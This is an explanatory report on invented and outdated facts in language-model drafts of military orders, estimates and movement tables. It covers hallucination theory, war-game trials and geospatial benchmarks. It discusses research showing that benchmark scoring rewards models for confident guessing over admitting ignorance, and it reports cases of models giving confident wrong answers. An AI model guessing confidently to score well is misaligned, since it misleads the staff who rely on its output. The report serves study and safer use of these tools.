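# Invented and outdated facts in AI-generated military staff products: forces, equipment, terrain and doctrine

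## What staff products contain and how language models get them wrong

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who plan and coordinate on a commander's behalf. It mostly produces documents for the commander or subordinate units, such as orders, estimates, reports and timetables. These documents are called staff products. Some staffs now draft them with language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The drafts read fluently, but some name a unit that does not exist or cite a rule from a manual the army has since replaced. The harm depends on who reads the document and what they do next.

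### Three products and the facts inside them

An operations order tells subordinate units what to do, in five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Its main readers are the commanders one level down, who write their own orders from it, so a wrong grid coordinate in a brigade's order can turn up again in every battalion's. The U.S. Air Force's *Five-Paragraph Order Training Tool Guide* calls the order the final product of a planning process and tells airmen that the format does not replace that process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out the seven steps of the Army's equivalent, the military decision-making process (MDMP): receipt of the mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action (the candidate plans), and production of the order. A wrong distance introduced during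 mission analysis can carry through the five steps that follow.

Nearly every line of an order contains something a reader can check. The situation paragraph names enemy and friendly units, with their strengths and weapons. The mission paragraph gives a place and a time. The execution paragraph gives each unit its tasks and the control measures that coordinate them. Control measures are named lines, points and areas on the map, such as a phase line, which units report crossing. *OPORD*, an Army lesson script, puts supply and casualty evacuation in the fourth paragraph, under "service support", the older name for sustainment, and notes that people often overlook the evacuation plan. The fifth paragraph covers the location of command posts and the succession of command. The task organisation, a list of who commands each unit, appears at the front or in an annex.

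An intelligence estimate is the staff's judgement of the enemy, the ground and the weather, and of what the enemy can and probably will do. The commander and planners read it while choosing a course of action. Much of it is opinion, but it rests on facts that a reader can check: the order of battle (the identity, strength, structure, equipment and location of the enemy's units), weapon ranges and the dates of reports. *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) is the Army's manual for the underlying analysis. The Army's staff reference guide adds tables of typical frontages, depths and march times for opposing forces, which a planner can use to check a claim that looks odd.

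A movement table is a timetable for a road march. For each column, it gives the route, when the head reaches the start point and when the tail clears the release point, where the column breaks up. Column commanders and traffic controllers work from it. Most of its entries are calculated. For example, a column 10 km long moving at 30 km/h takes 20 minutes to pass any point, and the next column has to wait for it. The Army had an ordinary computer program for this forty years ago. The program, MOVEPLAN, planned the movement of several units along one route from a common start point to a common release point, and Konczal, Robinette and Jacobs (1986) wrote its user's manual.

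All these facts have authoritative sources, the documents or databases that an organisation has designated as the correct record. Phase lines come from the map overlay, strengths from personnel and equipment reports, and paragraph numbers from the current edition of a manual, so checking a single order can mean opening half a dozen sources.

### Six kinds of error

- Invention: an order gives a task to an engineer company that no army has ever raised.
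- Substitution of a similar real item: an estimate credits an enemy battalion with the 122 mm 2S1 howitzer when it has the 152 mm 2S3.
- Inversion of order: the infantry cross the minefield at 0500 and the engineers breach it at 0530.
- Outdated fact: an estimate places a brigade at a garrison that it left two years ago.
- Wrong calculation: forty vehicles need 300 litres of fuel each, and the sustainment paragraph requests 8,000 litres instead of 12,000.
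- Omission of a relevant condition: a plan sends 60-tonne tanks over a bridge and leaves out its 40-tonne limit.

People use the word "hallucination" for all six kinds of error. Strictly, it means a statement that a model presents as fact but that neither its sources nor real-world facts support. Invention fits this definition exactly, but the last two kinds fit less well because every unit, vehicle and bridge in them is real.

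Calculation errors are grouped with invented facts partly because researchers call both hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier taxonomies in separating extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is a miscount. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The prompt contained the whole word, so the model wasn't missing any facts. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

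Omission belongs under the same term for a different reason. The sentence about the bridge may be true as written, but a reader will conclude from it that the tanks can cross, which is false. An officer who finds the plan impossible has little reason to ask whether the model made something up or left something out, but the remedies differ. A checker can find an invented unit by looking it up in the task organisation, and a wrong sum by redoing it, but cannot find an omitted condition by testing the sentences, because none of them contains it.

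### Why a model invents

The explanation rests on mathematical theory and on tests with civilian trivia questions; the researchers did not study military documents.

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model until it gives high probability to the text of a very large corpus. The model writes by producing a likely next word or word fragment, adding it to the text, and repeating. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains, in the context of laboratory work, that the model predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts, and that its knowledge includes outdated material and stops at a fixed cutoff date.

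Thousands of documents show a language model what a battalion's designation or a reference to a numbered paragraph looks like, but only the few that mention a particular battalion can supply its number. The model therefore nearly always gets the form of a fact right, and when it lacks the content it can still fill the form with something invented. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of tools that extract data from medical papers, describes a close parallel. Models tuned on reports of randomised trials, when given other kinds of papers, supplied the information that a trial report would have contained. An order with five fixed paragraphs has similar blanks to fill, though none of the work in that review tested one.

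Kalai and his three co-authors, two of them his colleagues at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned this intuition into a theorem. They begin by replacing a hard question, how often a model writes falsehoods, with an easier one: how often would the same model fail a true-or-false test? Let V be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and E the set of plausible false ones. The test mixes statements from the training text, all true by assumption, with an equal share of random falsehoods from E. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods. Then

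error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training text gives them. The inequality comes from counting two kinds of error, accepted falsehoods and rejected truths. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of the falsehoods, it writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. Each rejected truth has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the rejected truths take up no more than |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model gives the rejected statements as much total probability as the training text does, and whatever the truths among them do not take up goes to falsehoods.

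The next step concerns facts that follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard case, since knowing a thousand of them is no help with the next. For such facts Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of them whose question occurs exactly once with a real answer, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Suppose that 20% of birthday facts occur once and that a perfectly calibrated model has learned from 100 million examples. The bound subtracts 0.005 from 0.20 to account for the 364 wrong dates and another 0.015 for sample size, which leaves an error rate of at least 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the sample-size term is 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information about the error rate.

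Alan Turing found that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next thing will be new. The share of facts seen only once in training therefore indicates how many questions the model has never met, and on those it can only guess or abstain. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not allow for prompts or for "I don't know" as an answer.

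The theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, with only one way of writing it. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make the problem worse. The theorem describes a calibrated base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of the bound in the 2023 version becomes trivial once the corpus is large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless one makes a further assumption about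 probabilities. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the later work as "entirely theoretical".

Some military facts plausibly behave like birthdays, but that is an inference, and none of these papers tests it. A model cannot work out from a pattern which battalion held a given hill last March, or which paragraph of a manual contains a given rule, and few public documents state such facts. The calibre of a famous tank's gun is more like a national capital, which models rarely get wrong because the training text repeats it so often. Even the obscure facts resemble birthdays only loosely, because paragraph numbers run in sequence and neighbouring units share a sector, so the answers are not independent. When a question has few possible wrong answers, the formula gives no bound. For "which of the three companies leads?", for example, m is 2 and the term 2/m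 alone equals 1. Tonight's strength return is in no training text, so a model can report it only if someone puts it in the prompt or the system finds it by retrieval, which searches chosen documents and passes passages from them to the model.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, for its failure to do so reliably. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks the team examined worked this way. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's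 confidence exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds some tests. Three popular chatbots, asked what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a confident but wrong expansion, which is a concern for military documents because they contain so many abbreviations. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The team also ran four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points per error. All four scored below zero, so each would have done better to answer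 nothing. These results establish that the usual scores reward guessing, but the tests do not measure how much of any given model's guessing the scores have caused.

### An annotated order paragraph

The units and places in this execution paragraph are fictional. The battalion has three rifle companies, A to C, and four of the paragraph's five sentences contain an error.

> (1) 2-912 Infantry crosses Phase Line OAK at 0500 on 14 June and attacks north to seize Objective HAWK. (2) The battalion crosses Phase Line ELM and then Phase Line ASH. (3) Company D follows as the reserve. (4) The supply convoy leaves the start point at 0530, covers 45 km at 30 km/h and reaches the release point at 0630. (5) Companies prepare their orders using Chapter 10 of FM 6-0 (May 2014).

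| Sentence | Kind of error | What is wrong | Source that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | The brigade's order confirms it |
| 2 | Inversion of order | ASH lies south of ELM, so the battalion reaches ASH first | The map overlay |
| 3 | Invention | The battalion has no Company D | The task organisation |
| 4 | Wrong calculation | 45 km at 30 km/h takes 90 minutes, so the convoy arrives at 0700 | The route distance and march speed in the movement table, with the sum done again |
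| 5 | Outdated fact | A later manual has replaced the chapter | The publication notice of the later manual |

The fifth sentence is based on a real case. The U.S. Army's FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), superseded chapters 4, 8 to 10, 14 and 15 and four appendices of the 2014 edition of FM 6-0. But the Army kept the number FM 6-0 for a new manual, which it announced alongside the new FM 5-0 in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. If the sentence had left out the date, a reader who knew that FM 6-0 was still in use might well have accepted it.

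A language model that predicts likely text is prone to errors like Company D, because many battalions do have one. A checker would need more than one document to find all four mistakes, and one who read only for sense would probably catch only the convoy's arrival time. An omission would be even harder to catch. If the text left out that a bridge on the route could not bear loaded trucks, sentence 4 might give the correct arrival time and the supplies would still not arrive.

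Officers and researchers disagree about how staffs should use language models. Some hold that a model should not plan with terrain, time and distance at all, because that work needs measurement and calculation, which likely-sounding text cannot replace. Others, influenced partly by errors that observers saw at the Joint Readiness Training Center, an Army exercise site in Louisiana, would let a model write the draft as long as the staff checks every fact before release. Still others expect that most of the errors would disappear if systems gave the model authoritative documents and left the arithmetic to ordinary software.

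## The view that models should not plan with terrain, time and distance

In June 2026 Colonel Ryan Bell told reporters that his brigade, part of the U.S. Army's 101st Airborne Division, had found several uses for language models but did not use them to develop courses of action. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," he said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. He wanted a skilled staff to develop courses of action, though he thought AI could help test them once people had written them. Bell based his judgement as a commander on a year of use and an exercise that April, but he gave no example of a failed plan or count of errors.

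Almost every part of a course of action depends on the ground. The planner has to choose which road each company takes, and work out what it can see from the next ridge and whether it can get there before the enemy. A model can describe all of this fluently even when the terrain makes it impossible.

### The Donovan war game

The fullest public account of a model falling short at this work comes from the Army War College in Pennsylvania. In late May 2025 its Center for Strategic Leadership ran a week-long war game at the secret level and gave the players Donovan, a generative AI system that Scale AI sells to the military. The players came from the staff of a theatre army, the headquarters responsible for Army forces across a region, in this case North America. William Barry and Aaron "Blair" Wilcox, who teach at the college, wrote the original report, *Centaur in Training* (2025). According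 to its abstract, in the US Army War College's *Issue Papers*, the event was the first classified war game to focus on theatre army war plans. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and its Global Information Dominance Experiment were partners in the test.

Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan had no built-in ability to compute. If a player wanted a movement time, Donovan would "use its database to guess an answer". ("Database" probably covers both the documents loaded into Donovan and what the underlying model had learned in training.) Donovan also lacked geospatial reasoning, the ability to work out how places relate to one another on the ground, which made its movement tables even less reliable.

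Donovan also did not retain information from earlier rounds unless the users managed that for it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and anything outside that window does not affect its next answer. In a game that lasts several days, the model could suggest a route in the fourth turn that crosses a bridge the enemy destroyed in the second. A later tool, the Pentagon's department-wide AI site GenAI.mil, has a similar limit. According to DefenseScoop, large requests quickly fill its context window, and the user then has to prompt the system to continue.

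Donovan did not improve after the game. The experiment that paid for the licences could not fund further development, so the vendor had little room to act on what the players found. The game therefore tested Donovan as it was in spring 2025, without a calculator, and did not test whether adding one would have fixed the problem. Wilcox and Pfaff's conclusion is a purchasing requirement. If the Army wants movement tables, they write, "your AI assistant must perform the necessary calculations".

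Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, cite the same game as evidence that language models lack reliable computation, "real geospatial reasoning" and long-term memory. They also use it to argue against agents, systems that carry out a series of staff tasks without a person in between. An agent would rely at every step on the functions that failed in the game. If each of ten steps is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time.

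Wilcox and Metcalf also describe a second game, on 18 July 2025, in which a team planning for the Pacific used Donovan with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team needed half an hour to notice, and even then one member said, "The machine said it was okay." They call this evidence anecdotal.

Wilcox co-wrote all three publications, and each draws on the May game, so they reflect one group's experience rather than three independent findings. Neither article compares any of Donovan's movement times with the correct one, so readers can't tell how far off the guesses were.

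### What a wrong movement time does

Donovan could not do this short calculation. A column travels 42 km at 24 km/h, so its head reaches the release point in 42 ÷ 24 = 1.75 hours, or 105 minutes. The column is 3.6 km long, so it needs another 3.6 ÷ 24 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes, to pass that point. The whole march takes 114 minutes.

Suppose the column must meet another friendly force at the release point, a meeting the Army calls a linkup. The head of the column leaves at 0300, and the staff sets the linkup for six minutes after the tail should arrive. The table shows what happens if a model's travel time is 30 or 60 minutes too short and the rest of the plan is right.

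| Travel time in the plan | Speed it implies | Tail expected | Linkup set for | Other force's wait until the tail really arrives, at 0454 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 minutes (correct) | 24 km/h | 0454 | 0500 | None |
| 75 minutes | 34 km/h | 0424 | 0430 | 24 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 56 km/h | 0354 | 0400 | 54 minutes |

The other force waits that long at a place it chose for a brief meeting, perhaps within range of enemy artillery. Other parts of the plan use the same figure. If friendly guns fire smoke from 0420 to 0440 to hide the 0430 linkup, the smoke stops five minutes before the first truck appears. An error in the other direction also does harm. If the planned travel time is 30 minutes too long, the column reaches the release point and sits there for 36 minutes.

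The smaller error is harder to catch. Most officers would question a loaded column averaging 56 km/h at night, but 34 km/h looks ordinary to anyone who does not remember that the order set the speed at 24 km/h.

### Why a model has no map to measure

A language model receives a grid reference as it does any other text, split into fragments called tokens. An eight-digit military grid reference gives a position inside a 100 km square to within 10 metres, with four digits for the distance east and four for the distance north. Changing the first digit by one moves the point 10 km, while changing the fourth by one moves it 10 metres. Either error is one wrong character, and training a model to predict likely text takes no account of how far apart two answers are on the ground. *TurnBack* (2025), a test of route-finding, recommends new training methods that penalise errors in distance instead of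 mismatched strings.

Place names are no better. A model may have read a lot about a town, but the town's name does not give the distance to the next town, and several towns may share the same name.

The ground itself raises further problems, because most of what a planner needs to know about it has to come from measurements:

- Slope is the difference in height between two points divided by the horizontal distance between them.
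- Line of sight depends on the height of all the ground in between. An observer at 200 metres looks at a target 4 km away at 180 metres. Halfway along, the line between them is at 190 metres, so a 195-metre hill there blocks the view.
- Trafficability, whether the ground will carry a given vehicle, depends on the soil, the slope, recent rain and the vehicle's weight.

Orders seldom give heights or distances, because their readers have a map. Without elevation or soil data, a model can only describe a ridge or a valley the way orders usually do. A model that accepts images can look at the map, but it still has to work out heights and distances from the contour lines and scale bar.

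*WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning built on war games, says that models often misread sentences in which a unit north of a point joins another to encircle an enemy. The paper presents this as a reason for building the test, not as a measured result.

### What the tests have measured

At least one model can now work out distances accurately, so the claim that models cannot do this is too broad. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, built 57,800 questions of 17 kinds from a database of cities and tested 14 models without tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distance and bearing. For numerical answers the score is 100% minus the average percentage error, so an answer for a distance of 42 km would typically be about 42 metres out. Few models came close. The average distance score across all 14 ranged from 74.6% to 83.3%, depending on the region of the world. Even the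 higher figure means an average error of about 17%, or roughly 18 minutes on a 105-minute march.

These were straight-line distances over the Earth's surface. A column has to follow roads, and the distance questions did not test whether a model knew road distances.

Scores fell when the task was closer to how a staff uses grids. GPT-5.1 scored 90.8% at converting coordinates into other systems, such as Universal Transverse Mercator, the basis of the military grid. A high percentage can be misleading here. In the paper's example, the northing (the distance north of the equator) is 2,143,080 metres, so a 1% error would put a unit 21 km from its true position.

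Models did worst at naming the city at a given coordinate, where the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.0%. Wrong answers often gave a famous city in the right country or region, and in a related task a model took "Rye" to mean the English town instead of the Australian one. In a staff product, this kind of error would replace the correct place with a similar real one, which would make it hard to spot. The average across all models was 14.7% for North America and 2.6% for South Asia, so a planner may get less help in one theatre than in another. Extra training on the questions improved the models' geometry but reduced their knowledge of real places.

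Some of this weakness comes from missing facts. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) tested how accurately models located places, first from memory and then with the geography supplied in the question. Supplying the geography cut every model's average error by more than 140 km. For the largest Qwen model tested, the error fell by about 300 km, to 36 km. That is still too inaccurate for staff to use, but the comparison suggests that supplying the facts works better than relying on the model's memory.

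Models had more trouble with routes than with points. *TurnBack* tested whether they could reverse a route and return to its start, as a staff does when it plans a withdrawal along the road it came in on. Even on the easy routes, fewer than 12% of the answers returned to the start, and on harder ones almost none did. The same question could produce a different path each time, and the models expressed more confidence than their answers justified.

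*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to staff work, and its authors include two researchers from the Army's research laboratory. Military experts wrote more than 100 questions about a single training scenario, which included an operations order, spreadsheets and 50 maps. The team tested four models on 60 of the questions. Each model could list and read the files and open the maps, but had to find what it needed by itself.

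| Model | Questions from one source, one step (of 20) | Questions from one source, several steps (of 20) | Questions across several sources (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 12 | 15 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 9 | 14 | 51.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 21.7% |

The totals are a poor guide to which model plans best. To save money, the team stopped each attempt after ten steps and counted any technical failure as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often used up its steps describing what it was about to do. The pattern across the columns is still useful. Palnitkar and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with questions that combine sources, yet GPT-4o and Gemini did best on those questions. They attribute this to the models' tendency to answer easy-looking questions from memory without opening the files.

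Having a model write out its reasoning first gives mixed results. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), which covers eight kinds of task from predicting coordinates to finding paths, found that writing out the reasoning let small models catch up with much larger ones. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a multilingual set of geographic questions, found that the practice helped very little. Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can now do without help.

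### Calculators and mapping tools as a remedy

A simple reply to this view is that other programs can do the measuring. A developer can give the model a list of programs and describe the information each one needs. For the march above, the model would write a request naming the start point, the release point and the type of vehicle. A routing engine, software that finds a path through a database of roads, would return 42 km. A calculator would divide that by 24 km/h, and the model would copy "105 minutes" into the movement table. For line of sight, the model would use a program that reads heights from an elevation database. The Army's MOVEPLAN was doing the arithmetic for road marches in 1986, so the only new part is the model that fills in the request.

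Barry and Wilcox, two of Donovan's strongest critics, object to using a language model alone for this kind of planning, but they support combining one with deterministic software, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, they consider how much time and fuel an infantry brigade would need to travel from an airfield to an objective through difficult terrain. They write that a talented planner would take several hours to work this out, that probabilistic tools "cannot be fully trusted" with it, and that the hybrid would produce an answer in seconds. They say that war-gamers at the college have validated an interim version, in which a generative model imitates deterministic software, but they give no figures.

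The best figures on the remedy, giving models geographic facts and computation tools, come from civilian research. In *MultiGlobeQA*, this produced large gains, but scores still reached only 65% on measurement and on topology (which areas touch or contain which others) and 63% on direction, shape and uncertainty. They reached only 50% on a group of questions that included grid indexing and coordinate conversion. That result is discouraging because military staffs use grids every day.

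Military projects have tried parts of the idea. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes a system whose models first received the terrain as text. The models made errors about directions and failed to connect the ground with the movement of units. The developers then added a helper program that draws a map with only the relevant units, phase lines, obstacles and corridors. They also turned the terrain into a network of waypoints, so a route can follow only existing links and can't cross a lake unless a link does. The description supports the remedy, but it comes from the system's own developers, who were writing exercises, not live orders.

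The Naval War College divided the work in a similar way in Global 21, a war game with more than 700 participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, explain that simulation software helped the umpires decide whether forces had found and tracked certain ships, while language models helped analysts sort through the game's data. The arrangement was workable but needed more computers, specialists and space, and nobody used it to check a movement plan written by a model.

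Buying a commercial platform does not solve the problem either. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted a Palantir platform to develop courses of action for a battalion and tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals had written. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent. The team most stressed the platform's poor handling of graphics, which for a battalion plan means the map.

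Scale AI's position paper *Agentic Warfare* puts course-of-action development among the first jobs it wants the military to give to AI, but says that experiments so far have produced "too little comparative evidence". It asks for trials that compare staffs with and without the tools. Scale AI has an obvious interest in more trials of its product, but it is right that there is too little evidence. None of these military projects reports movement times from the same model with and without a calculator, though that experiment would be easy to run.

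Even a good calculator won't prevent every error. The model has to use it, and the behaviour that Palnitkar and colleagues saw on easy questions suggests that it may not do so when an answer seems obvious. A developer could deal with this by rejecting any movement time that did not come from the calculator. Wrong inputs are harder to prevent, because someone has to know the condition of the route. Suppose that 6 km of the 42 km route is a muddy track on which trucks manage only 8 km/h. The first 36 km take 90 minutes and the track takes 45, so the head of the column arrives after 135 minutes. A calculator that assumes 24 km/h throughout will still return 105 minutes, and the linkup will again be half an hour out even though the arithmetic is correct.

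A calculator does not address all of Bell's objection, because he also spoke of the art of war fighting. Wilcox and Pfaff argue that planning is valuable to the people who do it, so taking them out of key steps loses some of the benefit. A staff that has measured the route and argued about the ridge will know what to change if the bridge is down. None of these tests has measured whether a staff that received the same plan from a machine would do worse.

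## The view that models may draft if the staff checks every fact

Some officers agree that a model should not devise the plan but would let it write the plan up. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025), a guide for staff officers published by From the Green Notebook, describes planning as "a human-centered process" and recommends language models for the staff work that leads up to it. On this view, people make the judgements and check every fact in a draft before it leaves the headquarters.

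The main evidence is *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), which describes an April 2026 exercise by Colonel Bell's brigade at the Joint Readiness Training Center. The Modern War Institute at West Point published the article on 24 April. All three writers were captains on the brigade staff, and Lajeunesse was its innovation officer as well as a planner, so they were partly judging their own work.

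### What the tools did at Fort Polk

Each staff section had built its own bot during the previous year by feeding doctrine into language models, according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026). Bell said the sections also used the brigade's own procedures and formats.

When the division's order arrived, the staff loaded it into a tool that listed the stated and implied tasks, the limits on what the brigade could do, and the deadlines. The captains say that within an hour the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. Bell put the time at under half an hour in the press session transcribed by Wright (2026) in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*. Neither account mentions a log, so both figures may be recollections. Another tool drafted the mission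 analysis, and the staff decided which tasks were essential and which assumptions to accept.

The captains think the work with transcripts mattered most. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defence, describing the terrain, the routes, the phase lines, the objectives and what might change. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. After twenty minutes a transcription program had transcribed it all, and thirty minutes later a model had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's operations order.

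Models also built timelines and the first drafts of synchronisation tools, such as a matrix that shows what each unit does at each stage. One change to a plan can alter all of these documents, and the captains were glad to let the models keep them consistent. The brigade's executive officer used a model to write awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

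The staff did not ask models for courses of action or involve them in the commander's decisions: stating the intent of the operation, choosing the action that would decide it, authorising fires, accepting risk and signing orders.

The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates, so a 23-hour order complies if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the mission arrives. Bell said a brigade at the centre usually publishes its defence order at about the time the enemy's reconnaissance begins. His brigade's order was ready 72 hours ahead, and the battalions had time to build every planned obstacle and add more.

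The results are impressive, but nobody timed the same staff without the tools. The captains say most brigades are slower but give no figures. This brigade had also spent a year preparing, so some of its speed may have come from practice. Its tools ran on an unclassified network with a good connection, which the captains warn a staff may not have in war.

### The errors that the section chiefs caught

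Lajeunesse and colleagues report four kinds of factual error. The underlying problem, which they call "hidden confidence," is that a model can write a polished but false sentence with no sign of doubt. They quote none of the faulty lines, so the examples here are fictional.

The wrong unit designations could be substitutions or inventions, since the captains do not say whether the units existed. If an order gives the reserve's task to 1-912 Infantry instead of 2-912 Infantry, one battalion prepares for the wrong job and the other does not prepare at all. A checker can catch the mistake at once in the task organisation if 1-912 belongs to another brigade. If both battalions belong to the same brigade, the task organisation lists both, and the checker has to go back to the course of action the commander approved.

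Listing phase lines in the wrong order can kill friendly soldiers, because other units time their fire by those lines. Suppose a battalion attacks north across ASH and then ELM, and the guns fire on the ground between the two lines until the battalion reports crossing ASH. If the draft swaps the names, the guns keep firing until the battalion reports crossing ELM, after it has already walked through the target area. The map overlay shows which line comes first.

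The invented control-measure names sounded plausible but did not appear in the original order. A battalion commander told to halt on a non-existent Phase Line BIRCH will probably ask about it and lose only time. If two battalions each guess where the line is, they may halt in different places and leave a gap between them. A checker can use the brigade's overlay to confirm whether BIRCH exists. Its absence from the division's overlay proves little because a brigade adds lines of its own.

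The time-distance figures were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, enough to make a column miss a linkup. A checker can recalculate them from the movement table. The captains do not say whether the model's times were too long or too short, or how long the marches were.

Missing knowledge does not explain all of these errors. The staff had given the division's order to at least one of its tools, so the correct names were there to copy. A model that changes them contradicts its own prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination. The captains do not say which tool made which error. In the draft that began as speech, the transcription program could have transcribed a battalion's number incorrectly, or the plans officer could have misspoken. A model with more military knowledge would not necessarily have done better in any of these cases.

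When the prompt lacks a fact, instructing the model to ask for it may help. Instructions on DVIDS, the US military's media site, require Anthropic's model Claude to ask for the unit's designation, the name of the operation and a source order if the user has not supplied them. That removes one cause of invented designations, but the model can still miscopy the user's answer.

The captains say that their section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. The Army's doctrine writers take a similar view, and one of them told Task & Purpose, "I'm paid to check it." But a list of caught errors cannot show how many got through. The captains give no count, and they mention no independent check of the three published orders. Bell's remarks to reporters support their claims about speed, but he did not mention the errors the chiefs caught, so the captains' account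 is the only evidence of them.

A staff could roughly estimate how many errors it misses by having two people check the same draft separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. Together they have found 14, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, so about one error remains. The method assumes that the checkers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Inverted phase lines are harder to spot than misspelt town names, so the real total would probably be higher.

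### The proposed rules

The captains want a brigade to set up its checks before it adopts any AI tools. They say a brigade that uses AI without those checks is worse off than one that uses no AI, though they had no such brigade to compare with their own.

One requirement is a single authoritative source for each kind of fact. If the phase lines are kept on one overlay, the order, the timeline and the matrix all take the phase line names from it, and a checker knows where to look. Small Wars Journal describes a two-week exercise that tried something similar. The organisers had 61 students represent the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, and gathered the division's information into one structure on a data platform called Vantage.

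Version control, the second requirement, shows everyone which draft is current. Suppose that in the sixteenth hour the commander moves the attack from 0500 to 0600. A model given the old timeline will copy 0500 into the new order, which will then contain an outdated fact even though the model invented nothing.

The captains also want a named validator for each class of product. They do not suggest who should check what, but the intelligence officer would be an obvious choice for the enemy annex and a transport officer for the movement table. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), a study at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, found that students were more likely to use a language model when they worked outside their own speciality. One Army artillery officer was much keener on it when an exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. Students who worked in their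 own fields often learned nothing new from it. The person drafting with a model may therefore be badly placed to catch its mistakes, and a validator who knows the subject makes up for that. The study used surveys and usage data from a small number of students.

The rule about commanders is less clear than the argument for it. The captains would forbid a model to write the commander's intent "without explicit human validation". Read literally, the wording lets a model write the intent if somebody approves it, but elsewhere the captains say that no commander may delegate that function to a machine. A unit that copied the wording into its standing procedures would have to decide which of the two rules they meant.

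They also want Army schools to teach officers how to validate a model's output, and some of this teaching has begun. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, shows student staff groups conferring in November 2025 to validate a model's account of how the enemy would react.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The captains do not report how long the checking took, but their timings allow for a good deal of it. In the cycle they describe, they had a first draft before the thirteenth hour. If that order took the usual 23 hours, about ten hours remained for correcting, refining and approving it.

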